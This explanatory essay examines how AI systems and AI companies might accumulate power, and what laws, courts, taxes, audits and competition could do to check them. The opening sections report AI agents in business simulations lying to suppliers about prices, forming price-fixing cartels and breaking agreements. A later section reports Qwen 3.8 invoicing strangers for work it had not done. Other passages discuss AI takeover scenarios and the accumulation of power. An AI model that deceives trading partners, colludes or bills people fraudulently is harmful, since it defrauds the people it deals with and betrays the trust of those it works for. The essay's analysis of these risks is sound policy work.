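In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price, but the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also played four Arena games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with $10,530 on average, while the other two ended with about $8,000 each. None of the three colluded, though Opus 5.5 considered and rejected colluding about thirty times.

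Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, earlier in the year, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In its reasoning, it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". By Zimmerman's test, this would be coercive only if Fable 5 also kept the competitor from buying elsewhere. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs.

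Such cartels may not last. Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Models that behaved better have sometimes earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors but performed worse. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned less than Opus 5. But a model can evidently do well in this test without deceiving anyone, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying.

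### Profits that vanish outside the simulation

AI agents have done much worse with real businesses. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs launched fifteen businesses with $1,000 each and had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon run five each for 77 hours. Every business lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of 12 sales and a combined loss of $2,742, not counting the cost of computing.

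GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising, but it sold nothing and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, which often has to pay for advertising before it has many customers. Still, none of these agents could yet have covered its own costs.

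In another real-money test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided them. Another model, Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent that always seeks more resources. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than their combined starting money of $2,100.

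An AI system that fails in business can also be dangerous. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-run firms in a simulated economy often went bankrupt. In its experiments, the pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and the available ways to recover them were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web.

The vending simulations show that some models will deceive and collude when instructed to maximise profit, and that this behaviour can change between versions of a model. They do not show that an AI wants money for itself, because Andon Labs gave the agents their goal. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, quotes an Arena prompt that put even more pressure on the agents, with the warning that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would face shutdown.

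Models might also behave differently if they recognised they were being tested. Andon Labs' description of the simulation mentions no courts or police, so an agent probably risks less by lying there than it would in a real business. One vending machine can earn only a limited amount, so the test cannot show whether an agent could turn modest wealth into a dominant fortune.

### Would property rights make trade safer than conflict?

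Future AI systems might have goals of their own and be much better at making money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that current law would then encourage conflict between these systems and people. In their view, an AI that cannot own anything or enforce a contract has little to lose by fighting the people who might switch it off, and people who expect a fight have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems hold property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.

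Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a fight, and would gain 60 by winning and nothing by losing, so fighting is worth 30 to it on average. If people can take its earnings or shut it down whenever they like, peace may be worth only 10, so it fights. If enforceable contracts raise the value of peace to 40, it does better by trading.

But trade also makes the AI richer. If its wealth raises its chance of winning to nine in ten, fighting becomes worth 54, and the same contracts no longer deter it. Trade remains the better choice only if its value keeps up with the AI's rising chance of winning. People also need something to sell. An AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by buying their work and saving its computing power for more valuable tasks, but it might pay them less than they need to live on.

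Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have since proposed the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal form for businesses run by AI. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, but identifiable people would have to own it. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried the certificate.

This would give courts assets they could take away. An AI manager that needed the A-corp's money to pursue its goals would have reason to avoid fines, even if it didn't care about the law. It would also have reason to supervise the AI systems working under it, because a system with different goals might waste the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to run out of money and disappear.

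But fines deter only illegal conduct, and an A-corp could legally buy up its rivals at fair prices or become a town's only employer because the others had failed. The competition that Arbel and colleagues rely on would also favour A-corps that were good at keeping and increasing their resources. Human owners could slow the accumulation by taking profits out of the company, but only if they understood what the AI manager was doing and could replace it.

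*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people make friends with robots and campaign on their behalf, and more and more governments give some of them the same rights as humans. Robots then enter the workforce as legal persons, become the world's main producers and consumers, and come to outnumber human voters. They can gain nearly all their power legally. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people eventually starve.

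Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Their scenario also involves voting rights, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not need. Without votes, rich AI systems would have to influence human legislators, and the 2026 midterms suggest that this can be hard when voters object. But the systems could still buy farmland if the law let them own it.

Property rights might also be hard to withdraw. If a government tried to confiscate a fortune that an AI had built up legally, the AI would have the reason to fight that Salib and Goldstein want to remove.

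## What can stop an actor that is pulling ahead?

If a government lets an AI, a company or another country build up a fortune, taking it away later may be dangerous, so people trying to restrain such an actor have to act in time. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an online essay from 2026, uses "escape velocity" for the point of no return, which an actor reaches if its power becomes self-sustaining before the people it threatens can recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

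According to the essay, the outcome depends on how powerful the leader is, how fast it is gaining power, how readily its rivals join forces and how strong they would be together. The table shows how long the rivals have before a leader that starts with a fifth of their combined strength matches that strength, assuming the rivals are not growing.

| Leader's growth | If all the rivals unite | If rivals with two fifths of the strength stay out |
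|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 16.9 years | 11.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Doubling every two months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

A coalition that took three years to form could stop the slowest of these leaders but neither of the others.

Anthropic was growing at about the fastest of these rates in early 2026, when its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. Growth has since slowed to 45% a quarter, which doubles revenue about every five and a half months. The essay cites a price war started by Meta and an alliance of large AI companies in support of open-weight models as signs that rivals have begun to respond. According to the essay, Anthropic's rivals are still stronger together than Anthropic is, but this could change before they manage to act.

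### Napoleon, Hitler and the cases left out

The essay's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Each expanded faster than its opponents could coordinate, and each lost once its expansion slowed and they had time to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite being ideological enemies.

The coalitions against Napoleon and the Axis powers formed slowly and only partly by design. Austria, Prussia and Russia each lost to Napoleon and came to terms with him. The three did not all fight him at the same time until 1813, after he had lost most of an army in Russia. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and changed sides only when Germany invaded it in 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it, and Germany then declared war on it. The aggressors did much to unite their enemies, a mistake that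 an actor could avoid by buying out its rivals one at a time.

The essay also uses only cases in which the coalition won. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight studies of premodern and non-European systems of states, including those of ancient China, Assyria and Rome. In these cases one state came to dominate again and again. The editors give several reasons why resistance can come too late:

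- Every threatened state benefits if others stop the leader, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to them.
- It is often unclear which state is the real danger, and weakening one can clear the way for another.
- The leader can offer some of its rivals a share of the gains.

Ancient conquests show that rivals don't always form a coalition in time to stop an actor that is pulling ahead, though military conquest is an imperfect guide to economic growth.

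Countries that grew rich through trade may be a closer comparison. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances among the great powers. States often united against a leading power on the European continent, but much less often against the leading sea power, which cared more about markets than about taking other great powers' territory. When power at sea was more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and more frequent and larger alliances with it.

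If a dominant AI company or country resembles a trading power, many governments may prefer to do business with it, which might be reasonable for those strong enough to defend themselves. European powers could often tolerate Britain's lead at sea, but Bengal's rulers lost their state to a British trading company.

80,000 Hours is more hopeful because almost everyone would lose if one actor took over, including most people who are powerful now. But a shared interest in preventing a takeover does not guarantee that people will act on it. In Dal Bó's example, every legislator voted for a bill that they all wanted to fail.

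### Judges take years and officials take days

A government can stop a company even if the company is richer, as long as the police and courts obey the government. Its tools differ greatly in how quickly they work and in who can overrule them.

Antitrust is usually slow. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, 34 years after the company bought up Cleveland's refineries, and won in 1911. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court had ordered the company to leave its trust, but the owners reorganised under New Jersey law. By 1911 competitors had already reduced Standard's share of refining from about 90% to less than two thirds. Shareholders received stock in all the successor companies, so the break-up took none of Rockefeller's wealth, and he became richer as the shares rose. The government sued Google over its search business in 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly,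 but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

Regulation can be more precise because it can ban the method a company uses to gain power. Congress banned secret railway rebates in 1887. A ban 15 years earlier would have deprived Rockefeller of his most effective method. The 1887 ban also worked so poorly that Congress had to strengthen it in 1903.

Taxation can slow a company down without proving that it broke the law. Suppose a company reinvests all its profits and grows by 50% a year, while its rivals grow by 10%. A 40% tax on its profits would cut its growth to 30%. If it started with a fifth of its rivals' combined wealth, it would take about nine and a half years to match them, instead of five. The tax would have to take 80% of its profits to stop it from gaining on them at all. A company that could move its profits abroad would pay less, and a government that came to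 rely on the money might be reluctant to see the company shrink.

China acted much faster against Ant Group. Ant ran one of the country's main payment systems and arranged loans for which banks carried most of the risk. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Ma gave up control of the company in 2023. That year Ant paid a fine of nearly $1 billion and bought back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, around a quarter of the value expected in 2020.

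The regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant's lending, but the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too. They could act so quickly because Ant had no realistic hope of getting a court to stop them. A state with this much power over companies can restrain a dangerous one, but it can also punish one whose owner speaks out.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The American government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 are the best recent evidence of how a leading AI company fares against a powerful state. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept those terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit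 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a court's account, reports that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do business with it.

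Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

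*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. A customer that stops buying resembles someone declining an offer, because the seller can still look for other customers. Forbidding others to buy as well is more like making a threat, and it is coercive by Zimmerman's test because it takes away the seller's alternatives.

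Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

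### Eighteen days in June

The government's order in June took effect much faster than any of these court rulings. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related, more powerful Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

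The government was worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find, but it obeyed the directive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

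The order may not have been lawful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the restrictions before the end of the month. An official with doubtful authority can therefore shut down a product well before a court decides whether the shutdown is legal.

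On 26 June the government let selected American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it would let federal agencies test its most advanced models before release and would assign research teams to work on the government's security concerns. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

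The "escape velocity" essay, written before the August and September rulings, says that Anthropic prevailed in its disputes with the government because its technology was indispensable. Some evidence supports this. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude, the government restored Mythos to important users within two weeks, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the following quarter.

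In 2026 the American government was clearly stronger than its leading AI company, Anthropic. The company lost the use of its best products within hours and got them back after promising closer cooperation. It also says that the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, but that did not protect it, and Bove points out that a hostile government could have spoiled its plan to sell shares to the public. Courts limited the government more than the company's wealth did.

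In these disputes, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what it could do with Claude, and the Commerce Department was worried about cyberattacks. Neither was trying to stop Anthropic from becoming too large. A government may have enough power to prevent one company from dominating and never use it for that purpose.

### Keeping alternatives available

Several proposals would protect people's outside options. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

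Suppose the best AI model is worth 100 a year to a hospital and the best freely available one is worth 85. The owner of the best model can charge the hospital at most 15 for it, and can threaten it with a loss of at most 15. If the free model were worth only 40, both limits would rise to 60. Narrowing the gap between the best model and the best free one therefore reduces the owner's power over every customer.

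The owner of a shared model, or the owner's government, can withdraw access to it, as happened to foreign customers in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but those people still need computing power to run it. Sharing the most capable models also makes them available to people who want to misuse them.

Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining over data, which would protect the alternatives of people who produce information. A bargaining group could negotiate for payment, reports on how AI companies used the data, and limits on what they built with it. Vincent and colleagues argue that ordinary regulation would not be enough because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate their rules.

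For this to work, the group must be able to withhold something the company needs. Companies already have much of the old data, and they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. If news publishers holding 60% of the market refused to sell, a company might make do with the other 40%. High data prices could also help the largest AI companies, since smaller competitors might be unable to pay. The proposal looks most useful for information that is new, valuable and hard to replace, such as unpublished scientific measurements.

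### Sharing the profits and the votes

Governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money, or companies could pledge in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Both would reduce the leader's ability to reinvest, and the money could support people who had lost their wages. Companies might agree to such a pledge now because they think they will probably never have to pay. But somebody would have to enforce it after the company had become extraordinarily rich, when that would be hardest to do.

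Wider ownership of capital would give people an income that did not depend on an employer or the government's annual budget, but it would not necessarily give them any control. If a company's founders hold 10% of the shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one, they outvote the other shareholders by 100 to 90. Millions of people could own most of the company and still be unable to stop it from buying its competitors. Shares with equal votes would remove that obstacle, though small shareholders would still have to act together.

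### Finding out in time

Transparency rules aim to shorten the first delay in the race, the time it takes others to notice what is happening. 80,000 Hours recommends requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. It also recommends that auditors check models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve a particular person or group.

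Some AI companies have voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company says it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations the next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

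Such evaluators could discover that a company was keeping a far stronger model for itself, or using it in ways it had hidden. But they cannot order the company to stop, and a company that invited them in might later ask them to leave. They also mainly look for dangerous behaviour by AI, so a company could pass every safety test while buying up an industry.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would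 put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

That last power comes closest to slowing the race itself. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a company growing by 45% a quarter would be more than nine times as large by then. The proposals also target dangerous models rather than dominant owners, so antitrust and tax law would still have to deal with a dominant company whose products were safe.

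### What if the government is the danger?

A government can use its power to stop AI companies to make one serve it. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to take this seriously, because the government was trying to remove a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A regulator that could withhold approval for a new model would have even more leverage in such a dispute.

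This is a better argument for checks on the regulator than for leaving companies alone. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in law. Lin's ruling shows that courts can limit what officials do to a company, although it came almost six months after the designation. Some measures also give officials little they could misuse. A published audit, unlike a secret power to halt a model, helps the courts, the press and rival companies as well as the government. Wider access and stronger competition are safer still in this respect, because they leave less power in any one place for officials to capture.

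Efforts to prevent concentration of power might also backfire by drawing attention to it. If every powerful actor believes the others are trying to take over, each has a reason to try first. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers measures such as audits to detailed public accounts of how someone might seize power.

### Might one developer be safer than ten?

Some concentration could make AI less dangerous. A company without competitors would not have to release a model before testing it properly. If only one actor had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. A single dominant country would also end the risk of war between great powers.

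But the prospect of a monopoly can make the race more reckless. Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise a company's chance of finishing first by five percentage points. Skipping the test is worth 5 if first place is worth 100 more than second, but 50 if the winner gets everything and first place is worth 1,000 more. The benefits of having one developer would come only after the most dangerous part of the race.

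80,000 Hours argues that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the other risks from AI without putting one actor in charge. It also notes that audits can reveal both an AI with its own goals and an AI secretly loyal to its makers. It accepts that there are trade-offs and is unsure whether concentrating power would increase or reduce those other risks overall.

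The argument for concentration is strongest for the few capabilities that could kill very large numbers of people. A government could restrict access to those while several companies kept competing to sell everything else. If only one actor held the restricted capabilities, outsiders would still need to be able to inspect it, because no rival could notice its mistakes.

### Rules that only giants can afford

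Sacks's complaint that regulation would protect the largest AI companies applies to many of these proposals. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year. Such a rule could remove the competitors that might have kept the leader in check.

Amodei favours exempting smaller companies, which would ease this, but a company just under the threshold would have a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger one that already complied. Legislators could reduce this problem by increasing the obligations gradually with company size, and antitrust authorities could block such a sale.

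Exemptions help open-weight developers less, because some of them are large enough to exceed any sensible threshold. If a rule made them responsible for everything users did with a downloaded model, they might stop releasing models. The remaining companies could then raise their prices, and the hospital that used to have an alternative worth 85 would have to pay the higher prices.
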